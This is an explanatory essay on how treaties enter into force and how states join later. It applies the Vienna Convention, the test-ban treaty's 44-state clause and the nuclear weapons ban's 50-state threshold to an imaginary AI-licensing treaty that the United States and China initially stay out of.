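# Entry into force and later accession for an AI treaty that the United States and China at first reject

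## How a treaty enters into force and how states join it

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. It rarely binds anyone as soon as negotiators finish it, because states consent to it one at a time. It takes effect, or "enters into force", only when enough states, or certain required ones, have consented. Most multilateral treaties set this condition in a clause near the end. A badly chosen condition can keep a finished treaty out of force for decades, though negotiators sometimes treat the clause as a formality.

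The choice would be unusually hard for a treaty on artificial intelligence. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. If both governments refuse to join at first, the treaty would have to start with middle powers such as Japan, Canada, Brazil and the members of the European Union. These states would have to decide whether to limit their own AI development while the two leading countries carry on.

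The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets the ground rules for treaties. It opened for signature on 23 May 1969 but did not enter into force until 27 January 1980, after 35 states had consented to it. China joined in 1997. The United States signed in 1970 and has never ratified, but the State Department accepts much of the text as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

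### From adoption to accession

Suppose 70 states meet in Geneva in 2027 and negotiate a treaty under which every party must license any AI training run above a set amount of computing power. The United States and China stay away. In the closing articles, the negotiators appoint the UN Secretary-General as depositary, the official who keeps the original text and records what each state does about it. They also agree that the treaty will enter into force 90 days after the thirtieth state ratifies it.

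When the text is final, the delegates adopt it. At a conference, the default rule is a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, so 47 of the 70 are enough. Voting in favour does not commit a government to join. Only the procedural clauses (on signature, the depositary and entry into force) apply from the day of adoption, because states need them before the treaty enters into force.

Over the next year, 50 of the states sign, including Canada and Japan. Some treaties let states consent to be bound by signature alone, but large multilateral treaties usually require ratification as well, and this one does. Canada therefore has no duty to license anything yet. It has only a narrow obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime.

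A state formally consents to a treaty by ratifying it. Its government usually needs approval at home first, in the United States from two-thirds of the senators present and in China from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. That approval has no international effect by itself. Canada, for example, consents when its government deposits a signed document, called an instrument of ratification, with the depositary, which counts the deposits. Ratification can come long after signing. The European Union signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI on 5 September 2024 and ratified it on 15 May 2026, twenty months later. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and neither had ratified by the middle of June 2026.

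In the imaginary case, Canada is the fifth state to deposit its instrument of ratification. It has consented to be bound but has no licensing duty yet, because the treaty is not in force. The thirtieth deposit arrives on 1 March 2029. Ninety days later, on 30 May, the treaty enters into force for those thirty states, which become states parties and must start licensing. Japan has signed but not ratified, so it remains a signatory. The United States and China have no obligations under the treaty.

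The delay after the last required deposit gives governments time to prepare. For example, the United Nations recorded that the agreement on biodiversity in the high seas had met its conditions for entry into force on 19 September 2025, and the agreement took effect 120 days later, in January 2026.

In this scenario, Kenya never signed the treaty. In 2031 it deposits an instrument of accession, which is how a state joins a treaty that others have negotiated and signed. According to the UN's *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, accession has the same legal effect as ratification and usually comes after entry into force, although the Secretary-General has accepted some accessions earlier. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state that joins late is bound from the date it consents. If Japan also ratifies in 2031, its position is the same as Kenya's, though it joined by ratification,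 and both cases can be called "late accession". A superpower that changed its mind in 2035 would also join late, under a text that other states wrote and on whatever terms they had left open.

### What signatories and outsiders owe

Canada's narrow obligation comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. A state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. This is a much weaker obligation than complying with the treaty. Japan could probably let a company begin an unlicensed training run in 2028, because it could still license every later run once it had ratified. If the Japanese government instead published the weights of its most capable model (the learned numbers that allow anyone with the hardware to run it), the other signatories would have a much better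 complaint, because no later ratification could undo the release. It is uncertain exactly which acts would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, and courts have seldom had to decide.

A signatory can also easily end its obligations under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. The United States signed the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court on 31 December 2000. In May 2002, a new administration ended those obligations by writing to the UN that the United States did not intend to become a party.

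The article also covers states that have ratified and are waiting for the treaty to take effect. The duty binds them only while entry into force is not "unduly delayed", and the Convention does not define that delay as a number of years. This weakens any treaty with a demanding condition for entry into force, because its earliest supporters can spend years under an interim duty that becomes easier to dispute the longer they wait.

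Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented to it. However many other states join, they cannot impose a duty on the United States to license training runs. But the rule does not exempt a state's companies from the laws of other countries. If an American developer trains a model in a data centre in Ontario, Canadian law applies, including any law that Canada passed to carry out the treaty. The parties can also agree on how to deal with outsiders, for example by refusing to sell them certain goods. Such a non-party rule puts no legal duty on the outside state, but it can make staying outside less attractive.

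Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can also take on a single obligation from a treaty without joining it, if the parties intended to make that possible and the state expressly accepts in writing. The United States could, for example, promise to notify the parties of serious AI incidents without accepting the treaty's other obligations. Rights are easier to extend, because Article 36 presumes that the outside state agrees to them. The parties could give Chinese or American researchers access to their safety data without a signature from either government.

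### The condition and its dilemma

Article 24 lets the negotiators set the condition for entry into force. If they set none, the treaty enters into force only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound. Had the Geneva text omitted the condition, each of the 70 states would have had a veto. A negotiating state is one that took part in drawing up and adopting the text, so a superpower could have blocked the treaty indefinitely by withholding its consent, but only if it had come to the conference and helped to adopt the treaty.

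In practice negotiators nearly always write a condition, and the conditions fall into three kinds:

- A count condition requires a set number of ratifications, from whichever states; the treaty banning nuclear weapons needed any 50.
- A named-state condition requires ratification by listed states; the treaty banning nuclear tests needs 44 of them.
- A weighted condition requires the ratifying states to hold a set share of something between them; the Paris Agreement on climate change needed parties that accounted for at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions.

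Negotiators can combine them. The Paris Agreement also had a count, of 55 parties.

Whatever makes a condition for entry into force protective also makes it easy to block. Under the Geneva treaty, which takes effect after thirty ratifications, developers in Canada bear the cost of licensing from May 2029, while their competitors in Texas and Shanghai do not. Some of the training the treaty was meant to govern may move elsewhere. A cautious Canadian government might therefore want a clause that names the United States and China, so that the treaty binds Canada only if it binds them too. But either one could then keep every other state waiting just by not ratifying, without casting a vote or giving a reason. A required state that ratifies last can also ask for concessions, because the others have committed by then and it alone decides whether the treaty takes effect.

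A small group inside the required state may hold the veto. If a clause names the United States, 34 senators, just over a third of the chamber, can block the treaty's entry into force. Weighted conditions can also create a less obvious veto. If one state holds 60 percent of whatever the clause measures, any threshold above 40 percent requires that state to join, even though the text doesn't name it.

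A very low threshold for entry into force also has drawbacks. The agreement that sets up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed and will host in Shanghai, enters into force after three ratifications. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) points out that this makes an early start almost certain but guarantees little else. With three members, two make a quorum, so the organisation would in effect be a bilateral arrangement. Magliveras thinks its future would be in doubt if ratifications then failed to pick up. This may be tolerable for a body that shares know-how, since three members can begin and others can join when they see some use in it. It is a more serious problem for a treaty that restrains its members, because the first three would accept limits that did not yet bind anyone else.

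### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The Trump administration objects to global governance of AI as such. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported both remarks and an American request that the G20 not govern AI. Yet the same visit produced a regular US–China dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent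 said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). So far Washington has accepted only political understandings with one rival, which it could drop without breaking any treaty. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

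Beijing speaks more warmly of international rules. According to China's account of talks in September, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. China's foreign minister also signed the Shanghai agreement on 16 July 2026 with the representatives of 28 other states, and on 6 November the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026) decided to ratify it. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first state to do so, put the number of founding members at 38 and invited more to join, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). However, the agreement requires little of China's own developers. It covers civilian AI only, and the functions that Magliveras lists, such as capacity building, common technical standards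 and matching supply with demand, do not limit what a member may train.

The two refusals differ. Judging by its public statements, Washington would reject any binding global treaty, however well the middle powers drafted it. A different administration might accept one. The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, under President Biden, four months before Trump returned to office. China clearly accepts that a treaty on AI can bind it, at least when China has drafted the treaty and the duties are light. Whether it would accept one that other states drafted, or one that limited its frontier models, is untested, and its warm language about safeguards is weak evidence either way. If the Geneva negotiators adopted a clause naming both superpowers, they would make the treaty's entry into force depend on an American election and a Chinese decision about substance,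 and there is no reason to expect the two to come at the same time. If they start without either country, China's view of the text may depend on whether it helped write the treaty, or on how much China could still change when it joined.

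## The nuclear test ban and its requirement that 44 named states ratify

The best-known treaty with a named-state condition is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996. By its thirtieth anniversary, 188 states had signed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). It is still not in force because all 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it first, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not.

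### How the clause picks out 44 states

Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in Annex 2 have deposited their instruments of ratification. The article also barred entry into force until at least two years after the treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article XIV*, part of an online commentary, explains that the signatories needed this time to set up an organisation, build a monitoring system and pass their own laws. The ban could have taken effect as early as September 1998 if the last of the 44 had ratified by 28 March that year. A state that ratifies or accedes after entry into force becomes bound 30 days after depositing its instrument.

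Annex 2 contains a formula and then the names that it produces. A state is on the list if it met three tests:

- It belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the forum in Geneva that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996.
- It formally took part in the Conference's 1996 session.
- It appeared on one of two lists from the International Atomic Energy Agency, of states with nuclear power reactors (April 1996) or research reactors (December 1995).

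FAS's *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, which also covers the second annex, gives the reasons for these tests. The Conference had admitted new members, including Israel, on 17 June, so a cut-off of 18 June brought Israel in. The reactor lists tied the requirement loosely to the treaty's subject. The participation test kept Yugoslavia out. The Conference still held a seat for the former federation but let no successor state use it, and many governments feared that naming Yugoslavia would mean recognising the Belgrade government's claim.

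The Geneva negotiators of the imaginary AI treaty could copy this method by listing every state with data centres above a certain capacity. Such a list would look impartial, but Annex 2 has been fixed since 1996, and data centres spread faster than reactors. An AI list fixed in the same way could soon omit states that mattered and include some that no longer did.

### The negotiation in Geneva

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Several of them insisted that the ban should wait for all five and for India, Pakistan and Israel, the "threshold" states that had stayed outside the NPT and that other governments believed could build nuclear weapons. Some delegations would not accept a list of only those eight, or one that looked arbitrary. The reactor lists provided a neutral criterion that satisfied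 both groups by naming the eight along with 36 others.

Thirty-five of those 36 belong to the NPT as states without nuclear weapons. Carlson (2019) points out in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that the NPT already bars them from testing, so waiting for them to ratify adds little. The remaining state is North Korea, which joined the Conference in the same enlargement as Israel and tested its first bomb ten years later.

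Johnson, who followed the talks for a group of non-governmental organisations, writes in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* (2013) that Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt pressed hardest for the strict clause. Pakistan was presumably thinking of India, and Egypt of Israel.

Delegations discussed looser arrangements but rejected a simple count of ratifications, because key states wanted every country capable of testing to join before the ban took effect. The United States proposed requiring all states with reactors to ratify, with a waiver. Once the five nuclear-weapon states had ratified, a majority of ratifiers could call a conference to decide whether to go ahead without the rest. Britain opposed the waiver, and the final treaty left it out. Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, blames its absence for much of the delay. That seems doubtful, because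 the waiver could have been used only after all five nuclear-weapon states had ratified, and the United States and China never have.

Diplomats also discussed provisional application, in which willing states would apply the treaty before it entered into force, to get around a veto by one state. The final text does not mention provisional application. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, recorded that Canadian negotiators expected a strict clause to cause delay. The Canadians devised a weaker safeguard, a special conference of ratifying states.

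India's reaction did the most damage. In 1954 its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for an end to testing, but India turned against the draft during the final stages of the talks. In May 1995 the members of the NPT had extended it indefinitely, and many in India's political elite objected that this made the privileged status of five states, including China, permanent. China tested a weapon within days of the extension. India then asked for the test ban to include a commitment to nuclear disarmament by a fixed date, but the five refused. The negotiators had little time to find a compromise because they had adopted a deadline of September 1996, which Johnson traces to the American electoral timetable.

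India also objected to the clause itself. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, India complained that the provision had no precedent in multilateral practice and was contrary to customary international law. The customary law argument is weak, because Article XIV puts no duty on India, which remains free to stay outside the treaty indefinitely. The complaint had more substance politically, because the clause made India responsible for whether the treaty took effect for every other state. Johnson reports that India saw this as coercion.

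The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India could stop it from adopting the text. The talks ended without agreement on 9 August 1996, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. Australia then took the same draft to the UN General Assembly with 127 co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against and five states abstaining. This got around India's veto over adoption, but because the text was unchanged, India could still block the treaty's entry into force by not ratifying it. On 24 September, 71 states signed the treaty, including all five nuclear-weapon states, according to SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. India did not sign, and in May 1998 it tested several weapons. Pakistan then did the same.

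### The nine missing ratifications

Ratifications came quickly at first. The *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), from the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT, gives dates showing that 26 of the listed states had ratified by early October 1999. The total reached 32 in 2003 and 36 in February 2012, when Indonesia ratified. No listed state has ratified since, and the total fell to 35 in November 2023.

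The nine missing ratifications are those of the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the treaty either.

The United States was the first country to sign, but its Senate rejected the treaty three years later. In the week before the vote, leading senators of both parties tried to postpone it because supporters and opponents both expected the treaty to fall short of the two-thirds majority it needed. President Clinton joined the call for delay (Dannheisser, 1999, *Key Senators Seek Agreement to Put Off CTBT Ratification Vote*). The senators failed to arrange a postponement, and on 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted in favour and 51 against. No president has brought the treaty back to a vote. Barack Obama supported it but put an arms-reduction treaty with Russia first, and officials feared that a second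 defeat would do more harm than the first. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification.

China says it supports the treaty and wants it in force soon. Its government sent the text to the National People's Congress around 2000, and officials told Johnson in October 2012 that China would be ready to ratify once American ratification was certain. They had considered ratifying first but decided against it, apparently because they expected Washington to take a Chinese ratification for granted, leaving China with less leverage.

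Indian officials told Johnson, usually off the record, that India might reconsider after the United States and China had ratified. Pakistan's official position was that it would join when India did. States in the Middle East link their decisions less explicitly. Israel worried about intrusive inspections of sensitive sites such as Dimona, its nuclear complex in the Negev desert, and some Israeli policymakers hoped to trade Israel's ratification for ratification by Iran and Egypt or for pressure on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran and Egypt have backed the treaty in public, but Johnson thought both might be tying their decisions to Israel's conduct. North Korea had named no such condition, and she expected it to stay out unless it changed its nuclear policy altogether.

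These accounts are from 2013 and rest partly on private conversations. They also deserve some suspicion, because a government that promises to follow the United States gives up nothing until the Senate approves the treaty. American ratification might lead China and then India to ratify, or it might reveal objections that neither has yet had to state.

Russia ratified on 30 June 2000 and withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023, though it remains a signatory. Moscow presented the step as matching the position of the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Withdrawing was this easy because the treaty was not in force. If it had been, leaving would have required six months' notice and an explanation of the extraordinary events that had endangered Russia's supreme interests. Another state's ratification could have made up for the loss of Russia's if the treaty required a certain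 number of ratifications, but no other state can replace Russia on a list of named states. Tonga's ratification in July 2026, reported in CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), raised the number of ratifying states to 179 but left the number of named states yet to ratify at nine.

Over the past year, the argument has shifted from ratification to whether testing will resume. In late 2025, the United States and Russia both threatened to test again, and President Trump accused Russia and China of having already done so, which both countries deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). As of September 2026, the Arms Control Association had seen no active American steps towards an explosive test, though its director believed the White House was still studying its options.

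### What operates without entry into force

The treaty has nonetheless produced a working organisation. Article IV requires the system for checking compliance to be ready on the day the treaty enters into force, so the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna on 19 November 1996 to build it. The Commission has the legal standing of an international organisation. Every signatory is a member, whether or not it has ratified, and pays according to the scale used for the UN's own budget. The Commission's budget for 2018 was $132 million. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that funding problems threatened the monitoring.

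Most of the Commission's work goes into the International Monitoring System, a network of sensors that detect the effects of an explosion. Seismic stations record ground tremors, hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A data centre in Vienna analyses the signals and sends the results to member states. By September 2025 the Commission had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities. Many are in states that are keeping the treaty from entering into force. Johnson counted 39 in the United States, 32 in Russia and 12 in China.

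The network's first serious trial was North Korea's nuclear test on 9 October 2006. At 01:35 GMT, seismic stations around the world recorded tremors typical of a small underground nuclear explosion. Within two hours, the signatories had an automatic analysis from more than 20 of the network's stations that placed the event inside North Korea. The government later confirmed the test. The network has detected all six North Korean tests, the last in 2017. Its designers aimed to detect explosions of one kiloton, equivalent to a thousand tonnes of TNT, but it can detect much smaller ones.

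An AI treaty could create a similar preparatory body, but its monitors would have a harder task. Stations in Japan and South Korea can record an explosion in North Korea without North Korea's permission. Satellites can spot a large data centre in Texas or Shanghai, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. The AI body would therefore depend much more on access to sites, which a superpower outside the treaty would not have granted.

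Several parts of the CTBT do not work before entry into force. The ban is not yet binding as a treaty obligation. The treaty's governing bodies, a conference of the parties and a smaller Executive Council, do not exist, and no state can demand a formal clarification of a suspicious event. Most importantly, nobody can order an on-site inspection, in which a team searches the site of an event for evidence, because only the Executive Council can authorise one. The Commission has practised inspections, including in a large exercise at a former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in 2008.

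The lack of inspections matters most for very small explosions, which sensors may miss. The treaty forbids any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however weak, but it allows "subcritical" experiments that stop short of one. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. The American accusations against Russia and China concern very low yields, and without inspections neither the accuser nor the accused can easily prove its case. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. Such visits would not require the treaty to be in force. The Arms Control Association considers voluntary measures like these even more urgent than the missing ratifications.

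Inspections would also have helped in North Korea. Johnson cites officials and experts who thought a prompt visit after the February 2013 test would have settled most of the remaining doubts about its exact location and yield. However, inspectors would have had the right to go there only because the clause prevents the CTBT from entering into force without North Korea.

The early start also removes part of the reason to ratify, because signatories receive the monitoring data whether they ratify or not. Carlson mentions critics who think that the United States cannot keep taking the data indefinitely while rejecting the treaty. So far it has done so without much difficulty, and in the 2018 policy that ruled out ratification, it also promised to keep supporting the monitoring network.

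### Whether signatories are already bound

Some lawyers argue that the signatories must already refrain from testing, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention gives them an interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and a nuclear test would plainly do so. The five nuclear-weapon states endorsed this reading in a joint statement in 2016.

Carlson finds the argument plausible but shows how the United States could contest it. The State Department has not said whether Article 18 is among the parts of the Convention that it accepts as customary law. In 2016 a former senior official told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that senators had refused the Convention partly because Article 18 would create obligations before they had approved them. The joint statement also expressed the policy of the Obama administration, which later administrations might not share.

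The 2018 announcement also came close to a statement that the United States does not intend to become a party, and such a statement would end its duty. But the announcement reflected only the policy of the administration at the time, and the United States has never withdrawn its signature.

For states that have ratified, the dispute is over whether entry into force has been "unduly delayed". Carlson argued in 2019 that 22 years was not an undue delay, because the network was growing, governments were still committed to the treaty and nearly all nuclear-armed states had stopped testing. His argument is harder to defend after Russia's withdrawal and the threats of new tests. In any case, Article 18 does not apply to India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three non-signatories known to have tested since the treaty opened for signature.

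For the ban to bind every state as customary law rather than through the treaty, states would have to refrain from testing because they believe the law obliges them to. Most nuclear-armed states describe their restraint as a moratorium, a policy they can change, and Carlson concludes that a customary ban is probably not yet established.

### Conferences and proposed repairs

The Canadian safeguard became the second paragraph of Article XIV. If the treaty was not in force after three years, a majority of the ratifying states could ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference on speeding up ratification. Only ratifying states make decisions at the conference, by consensus, but other states may attend and speak. The first conference met in Vienna in October 1999, a week before the Senate vote, and the United States attended as an observer.

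That meeting seems to have had some effect. South Korea, Bulgaria, Switzerland, Mexico and Romania, all on the list, ratified in the two weeks before it opened, and a Canadian government account, *Entry into Force (EIF) of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, credits the conference with bringing in five listed states. The approaching conference may have hurried governments that already meant to ratify, but setting a date has done little to persuade the others. The conferences have continued roughly every two years, most recently on 26 September 2025, and each has ended with a declaration. In 2003 the participants agreed to draw up a contact list of states that would volunteer to promote ratification, and the draft declaration for 2025 again proposed a contact list of volunteers.

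Frustration with this process has led to proposals for bypassing the clause. The treaty's own amendment procedure cannot be used for this because it becomes available only after entry into force. States have occasionally found a way around such a rule. In 1994 they adopted a separate agreement that changed the seabed-mining part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea before that convention entered into force. Supporters of the test ban could likewise write a short new treaty declaring the CTBT in force among themselves. Carlson warns that the new treaty's effect would be uncertain unless every ratifying state agreed, and that some governments might have to repeat ratification at home.

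The ratifying states might instead waive the requirement that all 44 listed states ratify. In Carlson's view, each ratifying state has a right to insist on that requirement and may give it up. They could do so by a protocol or a resolution, then convene the governing bodies and act as though the treaty were in force, and Carlson thinks the treaty's legal status would come to match their practice. According to the FAS commentary, however, an Article XIV conference may put political pressure on a listed state that has not ratified but has no authority to waive the requirement. The drafting history supports this stricter reading, because the negotiators considered a waiver and left it out. Even on Carlson's reading, all the ratifying states would have to consent, since a majority could not impose a treaty on a state that had agreed to join only on other terms.

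Provisional application would not change the clause. Johnson proposes that a conference of ratifying states negotiate a protocol to apply the treaty among themselves, with a right to opt out, and that the UN General Assembly then endorse it. She believes this would increase the pressure on the states whose ratification is still needed. Carlson doubts that applying the whole treaty would win enough support, and some governments have already objected to the idea. He sees more promise in applying only Article I, the ban itself, which would need no new institutions or money. But if few states joined, critics could cite the small number as proof of weak support. He also thought it important to include the three nuclear-weapon states that had ratified, France, Britain and Russia, but Russia has since withdrawn its ratification.

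The Security Council could in theory do more than any of these schemes, because a binding resolution against testing would cover every state. But the United States, Russia and China could each veto it. In 2016, when the Council only called on states to refrain from testing, critics in Washington still accused President Obama of trying to bypass the Senate.

Most of these repairs would bind states that have no plans to test and leave out those that might. A waiver would at least allow inspections among the parties, but Carlson thinks the ratifying states are highly unlikely to go ahead without the United States, because it is so central to the treaty's purpose and to paying for the network. He also asks whether starting without a missing state would make it feel isolated and more willing to join, or relieve the pressure on it because the others had stopped waiting. Nobody can answer that from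 the record so far.

### The case for the clause

Despite these problems, the states that demanded the clause had a serious reason for it. A country that stops testing gives up its most reliable way of proving new warhead designs. A ban that bound China but left India free to test would have required China to accept that limit while a neighbour built up its arsenal, and Pakistan would have faced the same problem with India. The Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 showed that such fears were reasonable.

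The clause let the nuclear-weapon states commit themselves without running this risk. All five signed on the first day. France and Britain ratified in 1998 and Russia in 2000, knowing that the ban would not bind them as a treaty until their rivals had accepted it too. If the treaty had instead required ratification by any 60 states, it would probably have entered into force by about 2001, since 51 states had ratified by October 1999 and 105 by September 2003. But France, Britain and Russia might not have joined a treaty with that condition.

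Two facts count against this defence. The United States had as much to lose as any of the others, yet it was willing to let the ratifying states waive the requirement for India, Pakistan and Israel. And the five have not openly tested since 1996, even though they lack the protection the clause was supposed to secure, which suggests some of them could have accepted a weaker condition. Neither fact shows that Russia or China would have signed a treaty with a weaker condition.

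A shorter list would not have brought the treaty into force either. If Annex 2 had named only the nine states that now have nuclear weapons, Egypt and Iran would not need to ratify, but the treaty would still lack ratifications from seven of the nine.

The test ban's clause was a concession to powerful states that were taking part in the talks and were prepared to sign in return. The United States and China stay away from the imaginary conference in Geneva, so naming them as states that must ratify the AI treaty would win no signature from either. Delay would also do more harm than it did with the test ban. Most nuclear-armed states had stopped testing by the end of 1996 and held back while that treaty was pending, whereas American and Chinese companies would go on training more capable models.

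## The nuclear weapons ban and its threshold of any 50 states

In 2017, more than 120 states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) while every nuclear-armed country stayed away. The treaty forbids its parties to have, use or host nuclear weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It is the nearest precedent for the imaginary Geneva conference because its negotiators also had to decide whether to wait for powerful states that rejected the project, and they decided to go ahead without them.

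Under Article 15, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the treaty enters into force 90 days after the fiftieth state deposits its consent. Each state that joins later becomes bound 90 days after its own deposit. Ghana, for example, ratified on 26 September 2025 and has been bound since 25 December.

Any state counts towards the fifty, whatever its size. When Nigeria ratified and Niue acceded on 6 August 2020, each raised the total by one, although Nigeria has more than 200 million people and Niue about 2,000.

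### How the negotiators settled on 50

The UN General Assembly called the conference in December 2016, and it met in New York in March 2017 and again from 15 June to 7 July. Its president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, wrote the drafts herself after hearing the delegations. The first draft, the United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (22 May 2017), set the threshold at 40 ratifications and did not require any particular state's consent.

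Hardly anyone at the conference wanted the treaty to list states that had to ratify it before it could enter into force. A guide to the draft by UNIDIR (2017), the UN's disarmament research institute, described calls for such a list as "muted" and suggested two reasons: the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies were not there to ask for one, and delegates already had the test ban as an example.

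Requiring ratification by named states had not always been an obstacle. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention both required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and a number of other states, and both entered into force within three years. But those three governments had sponsored the treaties and wanted them in force, while in 2017 none of the nuclear-armed states wanted the nuclear weapons ban in force.

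The delegates therefore argued about how many ratifications to require. Guatemala proposed 25 and Sweden 80. A low number would bring the treaty into force sooner, while a high one would show that it had broad support. According to *Negotiation of a Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (Afina, Borrie and colleagues, 2017), earlier weapons bans had needed 30 ratifications for cluster munitions, 40 for landmines and 65 for chemical weapons. UNIDIR mentioned the 50 required by the Arms Trade Treaty as a possible benchmark.

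The second draft, the United Nations' *Draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), followed on 27 June and raised the threshold to 50, but the second paragraph still said "fortieth". Under a literal reading, the forty-fifth state to ratify would have been bound 90 days later, possibly before any of the first forty. The final text corrected the error.

The ratification dates in the *NPT Briefing Book* show what each proposal would have meant if governments had ratified at the same pace:

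| Threshold | Entry into force |
|---|---|
| 25 (Guatemala) | 4 November 2019 |
| 40 (first draft) | 13 October 2020 |
| 50 (final text) | 22 January 2021 |
| 80 (Sweden) | not by March 2026, when there were 74 parties |

Adding ten ratifications to the threshold between drafts delayed the treaty's entry into force by about three months. The higher number Sweden wanted would have kept it out of force for years, and might still be doing so. This may overstate the delay somewhat, because a higher target might have kept campaigners and governments working for longer. Afina and colleagues observe that such targets helped focus efforts to bring earlier humanitarian disarmament treaties into force. Even so, a number that looks moderate compared with the 122 states that voted for the text can turn out to be too high. Sweden has never signed, and Guatemala ratified only in June 2022, after the treaty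 had taken effect.

### From the vote to 74 parties

Under the conference's rules, delegates were to try for consensus but could vote if they failed. On the last day, 7 July 2017, the Netherlands asked for a vote. The conference adopted the treaty by 122 to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. In the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus and where India had blocked the test ban in 1996, a single opponent could have stopped the treaty.

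The treaty opened for signature on 20 September. Fifty states signed that day, and Guyana, the Holy See and Thailand also ratified, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fifty States Sign Nuclear Weapons Ban*. Sweden, Switzerland and the Marshall Islands had been prominent in the talks but did not sign. The treaty had 19 ratifications or accessions by the end of 2018 and 34 by the end of 2019.

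The nuclear-armed states tried to slow this down. In an interview in the Arms Control Association's *Ban Talks Advance With Treaty Draft*, Beatrice Fihn, who then led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), said in May 2017 that almost all of them were pressing smaller countries to stay away from the talks. In October 2020, when the treaty was just short of 50 ratifications, the Associated Press obtained an American letter urging states that had ratified to withdraw their support, according to the British campaign group CND, but no state did so. This kind of lobbying is unlikely to succeed when a treaty needs only a set number of ratifications, because any other state can replace one that gives in.

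Jamaica and Nauru ratified on 23 October 2020, and Honduras became the fiftieth state the next day. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, three years and four months after it opened for signature.

States have joined more slowly since then. Nine joined in 2022 but only six in the next three years: Sri Lanka in 2023, Indonesia, Sierra Leone, São Tomé and Príncipe and the Solomon Islands in 2024, and Ghana in 2025. On 10 March 2026 the treaty had 74 parties, four of them by accession, and 95 signatories. Altogether, 99 states have signed or joined it. Shetty (2025) pointed out in *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* that this is a majority of the world's countries. Brazil was the first to sign, in 2017, but has still not ratified.

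### What the parties gained by being in force

The treaty is now ordinary binding law for its parties. Article 1 forbids them to develop, test, make, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to allow another state to station them on their territory. It therefore already obliges these 74 states not to test, which the test ban treaty cannot yet do. Parties may not make reservations, which are statements that exempt a joining state from part of a treaty. A party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends.

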